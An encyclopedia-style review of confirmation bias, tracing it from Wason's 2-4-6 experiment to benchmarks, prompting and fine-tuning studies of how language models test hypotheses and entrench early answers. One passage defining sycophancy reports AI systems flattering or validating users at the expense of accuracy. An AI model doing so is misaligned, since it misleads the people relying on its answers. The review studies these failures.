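# Confirmation bias in large language model reasoning and hypothesis testing

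## What confirmation bias is and how psychologists measure it

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret or weigh evidence in favour of a hypothesis already held. In 1620, Francis Bacon complained that people who have adopted an opinion bend everything else to support it (quoted in Nickerson, 1998, *Confirmation Bias*). The best-known experiment on the bias is a number puzzle from 1960, which researchers have recently adapted for language models.

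Psychologists usually use the term "confirmation bias" for something people do without noticing. Nickerson largely excludes deliberately one-sided arguments, such as a defence lawyer presenting only the evidence for acquittal. The bias also doesn't require a personal stake. People defend beliefs they cherish, but they also favour guesses they have no reason to care about, such as one they made a minute ago about a row of numbers.

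The bias can affect which evidence people seek. In experiments by Mark Snyder and colleagues, participants had to find out if a stranger was an extrovert. They tended to ask questions where a yes would be strong evidence of extroversion but a no would be only weak evidence against it. Introverts and extroverts were likely to answer some of these questions similarly, so participants looking for an introvert could find one just as easily.

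Confirmation bias can also affect how people interpret evidence they already have. Darley and Gross showed two groups the same videotape of a child taking an academic test. The group that believed she came from a wealthy background rated her work above her grade level, while the group that believed she came from a poor one rated it below.

Finally, when people revise a belief, they give too little weight to evidence against it. Deanna Kuhn found that children and young adults often failed to acknowledge evidence that clashed with a theory they favoured, or remembered it as fitting the theory better than it did. *Nudging accurate scientific communication* reports a related pattern in adults judging research. Participants preferred experiments with positive results even when they thought the hypothesis was as likely to be false as true, and the preference was stronger among those who already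 believed the hypothesis.

Probability theory supplies a standard for judging such cases. How far a piece of evidence $D$ should raise or lower confidence in a hypothesis $H$ depends on the likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{P(D \mid H)}{P(D \mid \text{not } H)}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the evidence should not change belief in $H$, however well it fits $H$. Answers to Snyder's uninformative interview questions have a ratio close to 1. Fischhoff and Beyth-Marom argued that much of what psychologists call confirmation bias occurs because people neglect the denominator. They ask how well the evidence fits their hypothesis but forget to ask how well it would fit if the hypothesis were false.

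Anchoring differs from confirmation bias in that it means staying too close to the first value or answer encountered, whatever its source, and it can happen even with a number that nobody ever believed. Sycophancy means favouring what the user believes or wants to hear over what the evidence supports. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a tendency of AI systems to flatter or validate their users even when this makes their answers inaccurate. Unlike sycophancy, confirmation bias can favour a hypothesis from any source, including one that the model produced itself. The two overlap when a model adopts a user's hypothesis and then tests it one-sidedly.

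### Wason's 2-4-6 experiment

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Peter Wason (1960) gave 29 psychology undergraduates the triple 2, 4, 6 and told them that it conformed to a simple rule he had in mind. They tried to discover the rule by writing down other triples, with a reason for choosing each one, and the experimenter told them after each triple whether it conformed. Participants kept their written record in front of them, so they didn't have to remember earlier triples. They were to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it. If the rule was wrong, the experimenter told them so, and they continued until they found the right one, gave up or reached 45 minutes.

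The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order". Wason chose it because 2-4-6 suggests a much more specific rule. If a participant's hypothesis is "even numbers rising by two", a triple that fits it is a positive test and one that does not is a negative test.

| Triple | Kind of test | Answer | What follows for "even numbers rising by two" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-10-12 | positive | yes | Nothing: the answer would be yes under either rule |
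| 1-2-3 | negative | yes | It is false: a triple outside it conforms |
| 6-4-2 | negative | no | It survives: both rules exclude this triple |

A participant who proposes only triples like 8-10-12 will get a "yes" every time and can keep collecting support for a false rule indefinitely. The hypothesis also predicts the "no" for 6-4-2 in the third row, although that answer is easy to mistake for evidence against it. Only a triple that lies outside the hypothesis but fits the true rule can falsify the hypothesis, because it gets a "yes" where the hypothesis predicts a "no".

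Of the 29 participants, six announced the correct rule on their first attempt, 22 announced a wrong one first, and one never announced a rule. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 21 participants eventually found the correct rule. Those who were right the first time had tested eight triples on average before announcing a rule, compared with fewer than four for those who were wrong.

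Wason also measured how often participants tried triples that didn't fit their own hypotheses. He compared each reason a participant wrote down with the triple it was given for and all later triples, then divided the number of triples incompatible with the reason by the number compatible with it. The mean ratio was 1.79 for the six participants who were right the first time and 0.24 for the 22 who were wrong. Among those who made a second announcement, the ratio was 0.50 for those who got it right and 0.19 for those who were wrong again, a difference just short of statistical significance. The 1.79 figure is imprecise because it comes from only six people, but the gap between the first two groups is far too large to attribute to chance.

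This is the origin of the I:C ratio (incompatible to compatible), which researchers now use for language models. Jhaveri and colleagues use a simpler version, comparing each triple only with the player's current guess and dividing the number of negative tests by the number of positive ones. A ratio of 0.25 means one negative test for every four positive tests, and a higher ratio means more attempts to refute. Wason's version can be higher for a participant who changes hypotheses often, because it also counts a new triple as incompatible when it clashes with a reason the participant has already dropped. His two figures therefore can't be compared directly with ratios computed in the simpler way.

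Participants also often failed to revise a belief after learning it was wrong. When the experimenter had just declared a rule wrong, the next triple still fitted that rule more than half the time. Three participants announced the same rule again in different words. One first-year student began with "two is added each time", then announced three rules that all described evenly spaced numbers (the middle number is the mean of the other two; the differences are equal; add the same number each time) before she reached the answer after 17 minutes. Wason compared this to magical thinking, in which people assume that a failed spell was mispronounced.

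In 1962 Norman Wetherick questioned whether these results showed bias, because a triple alone doesn't show what the participant was trying to test. Someone who proposes 3-5-7 may hope to confirm "numbers rising by two", or may be trying to rule out "even numbers in ascending order". Wason responded with further analyses and new experiments, from which he concluded that some participants understood falsification but many did not. He had already considered that students might have assumed only one rule could fit 2-4-6, because the number-series puzzles they knew from school have only one right continuation. That might explain the mistakes of the 13 participants who announced one wrong rule, but not those of the nine who announced two or more, because the first rejection had shown them that a rule could fit all their triples and still be false.

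### When a positive test can refute

The most influential correction came from Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*. They agreed that people mostly propose positive tests but denied that this shows a wish to confirm. "Seeking disconfirmation" can mean either testing cases that should fail if the hypothesis is right or testing the cases most likely to prove it wrong. The two are the same in Wason's puzzle only because he made the true rule so broad.

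The advice reverses when the rule and the hypothesis are swapped. If the true rule is "even numbers rising by two" and the participant believes it is "any increasing numbers", then 1-2-3 is a positive test that gets a "no" and disproves the hypothesis. Negative tests can't disprove it, because 6-4-2 and every other triple that fails to increase will get the "no" that the participant expects.

What matters is how the set of cases that fit the hypothesis lies relative to the set that fit the true rule. For a participant who believes "numbers rising by two", the possibilities are these:

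| The hypothesis is... | Example of a true rule | Can a positive test refute it? | Can a negative test refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| narrower than the rule | any increasing numbers | no | yes: 2-4-7 gets a yes |
| broader than the rule | consecutive even numbers | yes: 1-3-5 gets a no | no |
| overlapping with the rule | three even numbers | yes: 1-3-5 gets a no | yes: 4-6-2 gets a yes |
| disjoint from the rule | none here, because 2-4-6 fits both | yes, always | yes, if the case fits the rule |
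| identical to the rule | numbers rising by two | no | no |

A tester does not normally know which row applies. Klayman and Ha showed that a sensible bet is still possible. Write $P(h)$ for the share of all cases that fit the hypothesis and $P(t)$ for the share that fit the true rule. Let $z^+$ be the chance that a positive test refutes the hypothesis and $z^-$ the chance that a negative test does. The cases that fit the true rule consist of those the hypothesis gets right and those it misses, so

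$$P(t) = P(h)(1 - z^+) + (1 - P(h))\,z^-.$$

If the hypothesis is about the right size, so that $P(h) = P(t)$, this reduces to

$$\frac{z^+}{z^-} = \frac{1 - P(t)}{P(t)}.$$

When the thing under study occurs in fewer than half of all cases, the right-hand side exceeds 1 and positive tests are more likely to find a refutation. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have an illness, and a hypothesis predicts that 100 people have it, 70 of them correctly. Examining someone predicted to be ill reveals an error 30 times in 100, compared with 30 times in 900 for someone predicted to be healthy, which is one-ninth as often.

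Most things that people want to explain are rare in this sense, and Klayman and Ha concluded that preferring positive tests is generally a good habit but fails in particular settings, such as Wason's puzzle. Only about one triple in six is in increasing order, so the rarity condition holds, but "rising by two" covers far fewer triples than the true rule, so the assumption about size fails. The best test also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. An employer who mainly fears hiring incompetent people does well to check the applicants who looked good, while a doctor facing a dangerous infection should worry about the patients who tested negative.

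A preference for positive tests is therefore not irrational in itself, and a low I:C ratio is evidence of poor testing only when hypotheses tend to be narrower than the truth. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this but keep the ratio because the rules in their version of the puzzle are generally broad. Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, argue that cases where the hypothesis is narrower than the truth are worth studying for their own sake, because accepted scientific theories have repeatedly turned out to be special cases of broader ones, as Newtonian mechanics is of relativity.

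Even in Wason's own puzzle, the number of negative tests can mislead. In 1980, Ryan Tweney and colleagues changed only the experimenter's answers, from "yes" and "no" to "DAX" for increasing triples and "MED" for all others. Participants made even fewer negative tests than usual but did much better. They treated DAX and MED as two rules to discover, so their positive tests of both rules included triples that people with a single hypothesis had left untested.

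### Terms for language models

A language model takes in a text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the step. The reasoning text it writes before its answer is called its chain of thought. Developers train a reasoning model to write a long chain of thought, and in some models the user can switch this "thinking mode" on or off. Bengio and colleagues compare answers with and without reasoning, using a riddle about something that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. The answer without reasoning opens with "sugar cube" and then explains how each line fits, for example that sugar is often kept on a high shelf. The reasoning model's text covers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before tentatively favouring coffee.

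An agent is a model that acts in a loop, using tools or running tests and reading the results. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) breaks the loop into gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. A model that plays Wason's game is a simple agent because it proposes a triple, reads the yes-or-no answer and revises its guess about the rule.

"Belief" here means the probability that a model gives to an answer, with no claim about inner experience. Researchers can read it from the token probabilities, though *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) cautions that these measure only how likely the tokens are in their context. Researchers can also ask the model. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) has a model rate its own earlier answer on a ten-step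 scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

Philosophers disagree about whether either number counts as a belief. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) set that dispute aside and propose a practical test. They consider it useful to talk about a model's beliefs if a single number, inferred from some of its answers, predicts its other answers and choices. If a model says an event is 60 per cent likely but turns down a bet that would be favourable at those odds, there is some reason to doubt that a single number can predict both.

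A probability also doesn't show how firmly a belief should be held, which is the subject of *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026). An ideal observer who gives an outcome a 70 per cent probability after ten observations should revise that figure noticeably after a surprising result, while one who reached 70 per cent after a thousand observations should hardly change it. To find out whether a model revises its beliefs properly, researchers have to give it new evidence and measure the change.

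## How language models choose tests for a hypothesis

The first researchers to give Wason's puzzle to language models mainly wanted to know how often the models would solve it. In *WILT*, Banatt, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on 50 hidden rules about three numbers, such as "all three are negative" or "the first two add up to the third". For each rule, a model could test up to 30 triples before making its one guess. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 14 of the 50 rules.

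One game played by OpenAI's o1-preview illustrates a common failure. The hidden rule was that no number may be larger than the one before it. The model tested five triples of equal numbers, such as 2-2-2, and got a "yes" each time. It then answered that all three numbers must be equal, although it had 21 tests left. It had also tried 1-1-2 and 1-2-3, which are negative tests of that guess, but they could not refute it because the true rule excludes them too. A triple such as 3-2-1, which fits the true rule, would have refuted the guess.

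Banatt and colleagues also separated choosing tests from drawing conclusions. They showed models the triples that another model had tested, with the answers but without the other model's reasoning, and asked for the rule. OpenAI's o1-mini found 19 rules from the tests of chatgpt-4o-latest, compared with 13 when it chose its own tests. Its choice of tests had apparently lowered its score, although chatgpt-4o-latest also ran slightly more tests per rule (14 on average, against 12).

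Neither this experiment nor a small one by Daniel O'Leary in 2025 measured how often models try to refute their guesses. O'Leary judged how similar a model's successive guesses were but did not examine the triples it tested.

### Guessing and testing in turn

Jhaveri and colleagues designed their version of the puzzle to measure this. Each episode starts with a triple that fits four different rules, including the hidden one. The triple -9, 55, -71, for example, contains only odd numbers, has its largest number in the middle, mixes positive and negative numbers and includes a multiple of three. The model guesses the rule, tests a triple, gets a "yes" or "no" for that triple and guesses again, for 45 rounds. It gets no feedback on its guesses. An episode counts as a success if any guess is right, even if the model later abandons it.

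The model states its current hypothesis as a guess before every test, which partly answers Wetherick's objection to Wason. These guesses are fairly stable. When the researchers took 100 guesses by Qwen3-8B and had the model guess again ten times from the same point, 82 per cent of the new guesses agreed with the original.

They ran 80 episodes in each of eleven settings, which include three Qwen3 models with thinking mode both on and off:

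| Model | Thinking | Rule found | Found on first guess | I:C ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | off | 6% | 1% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | on | 21% | 9% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | off | 23% | 18% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-14B | on | 34% | 13% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | off | 33% | 23% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B | on | 41% | 15% | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | off | 21% | 5% | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-70B | on | 35% | 8% | 0.32 |
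| GPT-4o | off | 11% | 11% | 0.25 |
| QwQ-32B | on | 50% | 11% | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | on | 73% | 9% | 0.66 |

Every ratio is below 1, so every model made more positive tests than negative ones. Qwen3-32B with thinking on made about seven positive tests for each negative one. All nine of GPT-4o's successes were first guesses, made before any test, so testing never led it to the rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the rule in 58 episodes, only seven of them on its first guess.

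All three Qwen3 models succeeded more often with thinking mode on, even though their I:C ratios fell, so better results need not mean less bias. Thinking mode increased the share of episodes in which Qwen3-32B found the rule after its first guess from 10 to 26 per cent, although a smaller share of its tests were negative. The reasoning may have helped it draw better conclusions from the answers or choose more informative positive tests.

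Higher ratios went with higher success among the thinking-mode settings and, more weakly, among the others. But the ratio depends partly on success itself, because it pools all tests up to the first correct guess. A failed episode contributes 45 tests, while a quickly solved one contributes only a few. Comparing solved and unsolved episodes of the same model is more informative. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the ratio was 0.85 in solved episodes and 0.56 in unsolved ones, and three other thinking-mode models had a similar gap. For Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B with thinking on, the ratio was slightly lower in solved episodes.

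### Two remedies from studies of people

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two techniques that had helped people with Wason's puzzle. In Think-in-Opposites, the prompt instructs the model to pick one feature of the example, imagine a triple with the opposite feature and test it. Given 12, -36, -36, for instance, a model might pick the fact that the last two numbers are equal and test a triple in which they differ. If the answer is still "yes", the feature probably doesn't matter. The prompt also instructs the model to test triples that contradict its current idea as well as ones that confirm it.

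Dual-Goal replaces "yes" and "no" with the DAX and MED labels from Tweney's experiment, and the model has to state a rule for each label. The MED rule is the opposite of the hidden rule, so the labels give the model the same information as "yes" and "no".

The researchers report that these prompts raised the rate of rule discovery from 42 to 56 per cent on average. Those figures match the averages of the six thinking-mode settings alone:

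| Average success | Ordinary prompt | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six settings with thinking | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five settings without thinking | 19% | 25% | 13% |
| All eleven | 32% | 41% | 37% |

Both remedies helped every thinking-mode model. For models without thinking, Think-in-Opposites helped a little, but Dual-Goal lowered success rates. The largest drop was for Qwen3-32B, from 33 to 10 per cent. Perhaps keeping track of two rules is too difficult for a model that cannot reason before it answers.

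The remedies usually raised the I:C ratio as well, but success sometimes rose without a matching rise in the ratio. Under Think-in-Opposites, QwQ-32B's success rose from 50 to 59 per cent although its ratio hardly moved (0.36 to 0.37). GPT-4o's success rose from 11 to 16 per cent while its ratio fell from 0.25 to 0.17. The prompt may help in some other way, for example by making a model consider the features of a triple one at a time and so form better hypotheses.

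### Training models to seek refutation

A prompt affects a model only while it is in the model's input, so Jhaveri and colleagues also tried to make the habit permanent. They recorded the tests that a model chose under Think-in-Opposites and the reasoning before each one. They then fine-tuned a model (trained it further) to produce the same text after the ordinary prompt. The training examples included tests from failed episodes but no guesses about the rule, and the evaluation used different rules. They also trained Qwen3-8B on tests chosen by the larger Qwen3-32B. All these models had thinking mode on.

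| Model | Tests it was trained on | Rule found | I:C ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | none | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | its own, Think-in-Opposites | 35% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B's, ordinary prompt | 44% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B's, Think-in-Opposites | 59% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-32B | none | 41% | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-32B | its own, Think-in-Opposites | 64% | 0.33 |

Training raised success in every case, though the gain for Qwen3-8B on its own tests was just short of statistical significance. Qwen3-8B doubled its success after learning from Qwen3-32B's ordinary tests, although Qwen3-32B's I:C ratio was only 0.14 and Qwen3-8B's own ratio did not change significantly. Qwen3-8B must have learned something from the larger model besides making more negative tests.

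To test whether the habit carries over to a different problem, the researchers used the Blicket task, which developmental psychologists devised to study how children reason about causes. Some objects, called "blickets", can switch on a machine, and the player works out which ones they are by placing objects on it. This version has four or eight objects, two or three of them blickets. Depending on the rule, the machine switches on when at least one blicket, all of them or exactly one is on it. A positive test is a set of objects that should switch the machine on if the player's current guess is right.

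Fine-tuning did not include the Blicket task, but it raised the share of episodes in which Qwen3-32B found both the blickets and the rule from 57 to 77 per cent, and the model's I:C ratio from 0.54 to 0.88. The untrained model reached 86 per cent with a Think-in-Opposites prompt written for the task. Qwen3-8B showed no significant transfer, improving only from 32 to 34 per cent after training on its own tests.

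The last trial used competition mathematics. After each wrong answer, the model was told only that the answer was wrong, and it could try again up to five times. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 problems, the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B solved 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the model without fine-tuning. On the harder Beyond AIME set, it solved 40 per cent, compared with 30 per cent. Qwen3-32B's gains were too small to be significant (from 73 to 80 per cent on AIME 2025).

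The result is surprising for a model trained only on number triples, but its connection to confirmation bias is loose, because the model does not choose evidence in this trial and already has the information that its answer is wrong. It may have learned to try something different instead of repeating its first approach. Its general skill at mathematics did not improve, at least on easy problems. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell by two percentage points.

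### FalsifyBench: word categories instead of numbers

In Jhaveri and colleagues' game, a positive test can often refute a wrong guess, for example when a model guesses "all odd" and the rule is "the middle number is largest". Bertolazzi and colleagues wanted games in which refuting a wrong guess would usually require a negative test. They also expected that models' training data included the 2-4-6 task, so they replaced numbers with words.

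In FalsifyBench the hidden rule is a broad category, such as "animal", and the three starting words come from a narrower category inside it, such as "vertebrate", so a player's first hypothesis is usually too narrow. The player has 20 turns. On each turn it either tests three new words, stating its hypothesis and its reason for choosing them, or guesses the category and is told whether the guess is right. The same model answers the player's questions in separate calls. A human annotator checked samples of these answers, and the mistakes had no clear effect on whether the player won.

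Twelve models played 100 games each. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat won the most, 75 per cent, and only 27.3 per cent of its tests were positive. That corresponds to an I:C ratio of about 2.7, far above any in Jhaveri and colleagues' experiment, although Bertolazzi and colleagues classified tests by what the player seemed to intend. The best instruction-tuned model (one trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length first) was DeepSeek-V3.1, which won 41 per cent. Between 66 and 82 per cent of the instruction-tuned models' tests were positive. Some reasoning models won fewer games than DeepSeek-V3.1, including the small models GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, which won only 12 and 21 per cent.

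Across the twelve models, those with a larger share of positive tests tended to win fewer games (correlation -0.779). To check whether negative tests were more useful, Bertolazzi and colleagues had GPT-5-Mini compare the hypothesis with the hidden category at every test. For most models, the hypothesis was too narrow in more than half of the tests, and only a negative test can refute a hypothesis that is too narrow. They also used these comparisons to count the tests that refuted the current hypothesis. The share ranged from 18 per cent for Llama-4-Maverick to 59 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B, and it tended to be lower for models with a larger share of positive tests (correlation -0.937).

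### Whether the choice of tests explains the failures

These correlations depend on the games' design, which favours negative tests in both experiments. A model that always used negative tests would look excellent in FalsifyBench but could do badly where hypotheses tend to be too broad. Neither experiment shows whether models change how they test when a different approach would work better.

A correlation across models also cannot establish the cause, because models that are better at reasoning generally may both make more negative tests and win more games. Bertolazzi and colleagues partly rule out this explanation by comparing games played by the same model. In the games GPT-5.2-Chat won, 20 per cent of its tests were positive, compared with 50 per cent in the games it lost. For GPT-OSS-20B, the figures were 17 and 53 per cent. However, some games are harder than others, and a model may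 start testing differently because it is losing.

Lost games also involved poor hypotheses. Models sometimes proposed spelling rules, such as "all items start with the letter a". GPT-5.2-Chat proposed at least one hypothesis about the form of the words in 92 per cent of its lost games. This may be partly a result of losing, since a losing player has more turns in which to run out of sensible ideas. But in one lost game, good tests did little to help. The hidden category was "artifact" and the starting words were "relay", "primary coil" and "solenoid". GPT-5.2-Chat made nine negative tests and only five positive ones. It learned that chairs, cars and computers fit the rule while rocks, trees and rivers do not, and then guessed that every word must contain the letter "o", which "relay" does not.

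Models can also find the right answer but fail to commit to it, as some of the stronger ones did in FalsifyBench. In *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, Louapre (2026) had 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, play Eleusis, a card game in which players work out a secret rule. He placed the models on a scale from overcautious to reckless.

The Blicket task has a similar complication. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen and colleagues (2025) studied an earlier text version of the task. According to the summary in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), models reliably discovered rules where any one blicket is enough but failed on rules that require all of them. Adults also favour "any" rules. A model that favours these rules from the start may fail because of the hypotheses it considers, no matter which tests it runs.

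The prompting and fine-tuning experiments provide stronger causal evidence because they change a given model's behaviour and measure the result on the same episodes, so differences in ability between models cannot explain the gains. The fine-tuning is especially informative because the researchers trained models only to choose tests, not to guess rules, yet the models found more rules. However, it does not isolate the effect of negative testing, because the training text also included the reasoning behind each test.

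One of Jhaveri and colleagues' checks suggests that negative tests matter less in some conditions. They gave three Qwen3 models a list of possible rules, told them that all were equally likely and allowed only four tests. Think-in-Opposites roughly doubled the I:C ratios of Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, to about 2, but their success rates stayed just under 80 per cent. Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 69 to 78 per cent. The researchers think the task was too easy for the choice of tests to make much difference. Another possibility is that negative tests help mainly when a model would otherwise never think of the right rule.

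Models can also recognise a refuting test when someone else supplies the hypothesis. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on another of Wason's puzzles, where the player picks which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. For the rule "if a card has an odd number on one side, the other side has an uppercase letter", the right choices are the odd number and the lowercase letter, because only those cards could break the rule. People tend to choose the odd number and the uppercase letter, which looks like an attempt to confirm the rule.

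This pattern may instead be matching bias, a tendency to pick whatever the rule mentions. The two explanations predict different choices when the rule says "not an uppercase letter", because the uppercase card is mentioned in the rule but can also refute it. On rules about obligations, such as "if blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves", the models' errors fitted matching bias better than confirmation bias. The pattern was less consistent for reasoning models on arbitrary rules like the one about letters.

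On those arbitrary rules, Qwen3-32B included the letter card that could refute the rule in 90 per cent of its answers, but it often added an unnecessary card and got only 60 per cent of the problems entirely right. In the number game, with thinking on, the same model made seven positive tests for every negative one. The card puzzle gives the model the rule and all four possible tests, whereas in the number game the model has to come up with both the hypothesis and a triple that might refute it.

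## How an answer already given shapes later reasoning

Everything a language model writes becomes part of its input, so an early guess can influence the reasoning meant to check it. If a chain of thought starts with "this looks like a rule about even numbers", the model is usually more likely to continue with text that agrees with that sentence than with text that contradicts it.

In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) propose that the first few tokens of a model's reasoning act as a hypothesis and that later tokens mostly agree with it, which they call hypothesis lock-in. In their account, the model's stated confidence rises as the text becomes longer and more consistent, whether or not the hypothesis is true. Beyond some length, more reasoning should therefore make a model more overconfident.

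Their evidence for this is weak. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 47 trick questions under four limits on the length of its reasoning. Some confident wrong answers recurred when the limit rose from zero to about 128 tokens. But the calibration error, which measures the mismatch between stated confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.104 at 128 tokens to 0.015 at about 2,048, whereas lock-in predicts a rise. The paper also reports average confidence more than 0.25 above accuracy at every limit, which is impossible if the calibration error was only 0.015.

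*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes a more persistent error. One open-weight model answered the same trick question 210 times, recommending the wrong option (walking) 194 times and the right one (driving) ten times. With thinking mode on, it still chose walking in at least 85 per cent of samples under every prompt. An answer format that required an action early produced the error every time, compared with 85 per cent for the bare question, but with only 20 samples per condition, that is a difference of three answers. Since the model failed almost every time, the question may simply be too hard for it, whether or not it answers before reasoning.

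Models may also rarely state the hypothesis they are locked into. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) found that models explicitly committed to the wrong hypothesis in their chain of thought in only 7.5 per cent of cases, and later revised a fifth of those commitments. Researchers therefore need more than the written reasoning to find out when a model settles on an answer.

### When the answer stops changing

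In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted a model's reasoning after each sentence and made it answer immediately. Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32 per cent of queries, and it wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change.

This looks like a model justifying a decision it has already made, but some of the tasks may have needed no reasoning. For example, the answers hardly ever changed when the task was to pick a suitable software tool, which is what good reasoning would produce if the first answers were right.

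Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used a similar method on gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B. To exclude easy cases, they kept only problems that the model got wrong without reasoning and where reasoning raised its probability for the correct answer by at least 0.5. The models still tended to settle on an answer abruptly. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump in confidence from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma 4 reached this point after 13 to 23 per cent of its reasoning, depending on the problem set, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 per cent. The models often went on to write that they were rechecking the answer, but this had little or no effect on it.

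The researchers then altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. The model kept its answer in 61 per cent of runs when they changed a fifth of the numbers before the jump, and in 95 per cent when they changed a fifth of those after it. Before the jump, the model had sometimes favoured a different answer with high confidence and then dropped it, which is the opposite of lock-in.

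Settling on an answer early is therefore not a sign of bias if the preceding reasoning steps produced that answer. The ineffective rechecking doesn't show bias here either, because the researchers had selected cases in which reasoning led towards the right answer, and a sound check should not change a right answer. Better evidence would be a model keeping a wrong answer after a check that could have revealed the error.

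### Beliefs held before the reasoning starts

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured what a model believed before it reasoned. They used multiple-choice questions and read the probability that the model gave to each option when it had to answer directly. They then split chain of thought into two stages. Given a question $Q$, the model first writes reasoning $R$ and then uses it to choose an answer $A$:

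$$P(A, R \mid Q) = P(R \mid Q)\,P(A \mid Q, R)$$

A prior belief could affect the first stage by making the reasoning one-sided, and the second by making the model disregard reasoning that supports a different answer.

Wan and colleagues measured the strength of a belief by the entropy of the direct answer, which for $n$ options is

$$-\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(A_i \mid Q)\log P(A_i \mid Q).$$

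Normalized entropy equals 1 when all options are equally likely and 0 when the model assigns all probability to one option, so lower values mean a stronger belief. With two options, a split of 90 to 10 gives about 0.47.

One study tested Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B, focusing on Mistral-7B's performance on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions. When Mistral-7B already strongly favoured an answer, its reasoning was shorter, gave fewer grounds for rejecting the other options, and more often supported that answer. Confident answers, including wrong ones, also tended to stay the same after the reasoning.

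Confirmation bias might help explain why reasoning helps more on some tasks than others. Reasoning lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 71.1 to 69.0 per cent but raised it on algebra problems from 21.7 to 34.3 per cent. Wan and colleagues argue that everyday questions leave more room for bias because the model has to recall the relevant facts. When they supplied the facts on another set of questions, the gain from reasoning roughly doubled for Mistral-7B (from 3.5 to 7.4 percentage points) and Llama3-8B (from 2.6 to 5.7), but fell for OLMo2-7B (from 3.5 to 2.6).

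To study the second stage, they gave one model the reasoning of another. They chose questions where this reasoning contradicted the second model's own direct answer and contained enough information to answer the question. The table shows how often the second model adopted the answer that the reasoning supported:

| Questions | Reasoning from | Answer from | Strong belief | Medium belief | Weak belief |
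|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | 0.50 | 0.636 | 0.776 |
| CommonsenseQA | OLMo2-7B | Mistral-7B | 0.51 | 0.718 | 0.833 |
| SocialIQA | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | 0.417 | 0.425 | 0.565 |
| SocialIQA | OLMo2-7B | Mistral-7B | 0.38 | 0.567 | 0.698 |

In every pairing, a model followed contrary reasoning less often when its own belief was strong. But an unbiased reasoner would do this too, since someone who is nearly certain should need more persuading. The borrowed reasoning may also be wrong, and a model that is confident and correct should keep its answer. Wan and colleagues did not work out how large the gap should be for a rational reasoner, so we cannot conclude from the table that it is too large.

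Most of their other evidence is correlational, and questions that produce strong beliefs may differ from the rest in many ways. The three models are also small and old by 2026 standards. None was a reasoning model, so the results provide little evidence about models that regularly reconsider their answers in a long chain of thought.

### Predictable changes of belief

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) offers a standard for judging reasoning that does not require knowing the right answer. It starts from the principle that a rational reasoner's change of belief cannot be predicted from its prior belief. Someone who is 80 per cent sure of something but expects to be 85 per cent sure after thinking it over should already be 85 per cent sure. A rational reasoner may change its mind a great deal, but the expected change must be zero whatever its prior belief.

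To test this, the researchers collect many pairs of earlier and later beliefs and fit a straight line:

$$b_{\text{later}} - b_{\text{prior}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, b_{\text{prior}} + \varepsilon$$

The score is the slope, $\beta_1$, which should be zero for a rational reasoner, apart from chance. If it is 0.10, the expected changes from priors of 0.8 and 0.2 differ by 0.06. With $\beta_0 = -0.05$, for example, a belief of 0.8 rises to 0.83 on average and a belief of 0.2 falls to 0.17. Both move further in the direction they already lean, a pattern He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

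The tests covered GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama 4 models on three tasks: forecasting world events, judging opinions from the Reddit forum Change My View, and deciding whether a conference should accept a paper. With three prompts, there were 54 combinations for chain of thought. The score, which is a slope for a single step of reasoning, was positive in 51 of them and averaged 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for opinions. The effect could build up over a long chain.

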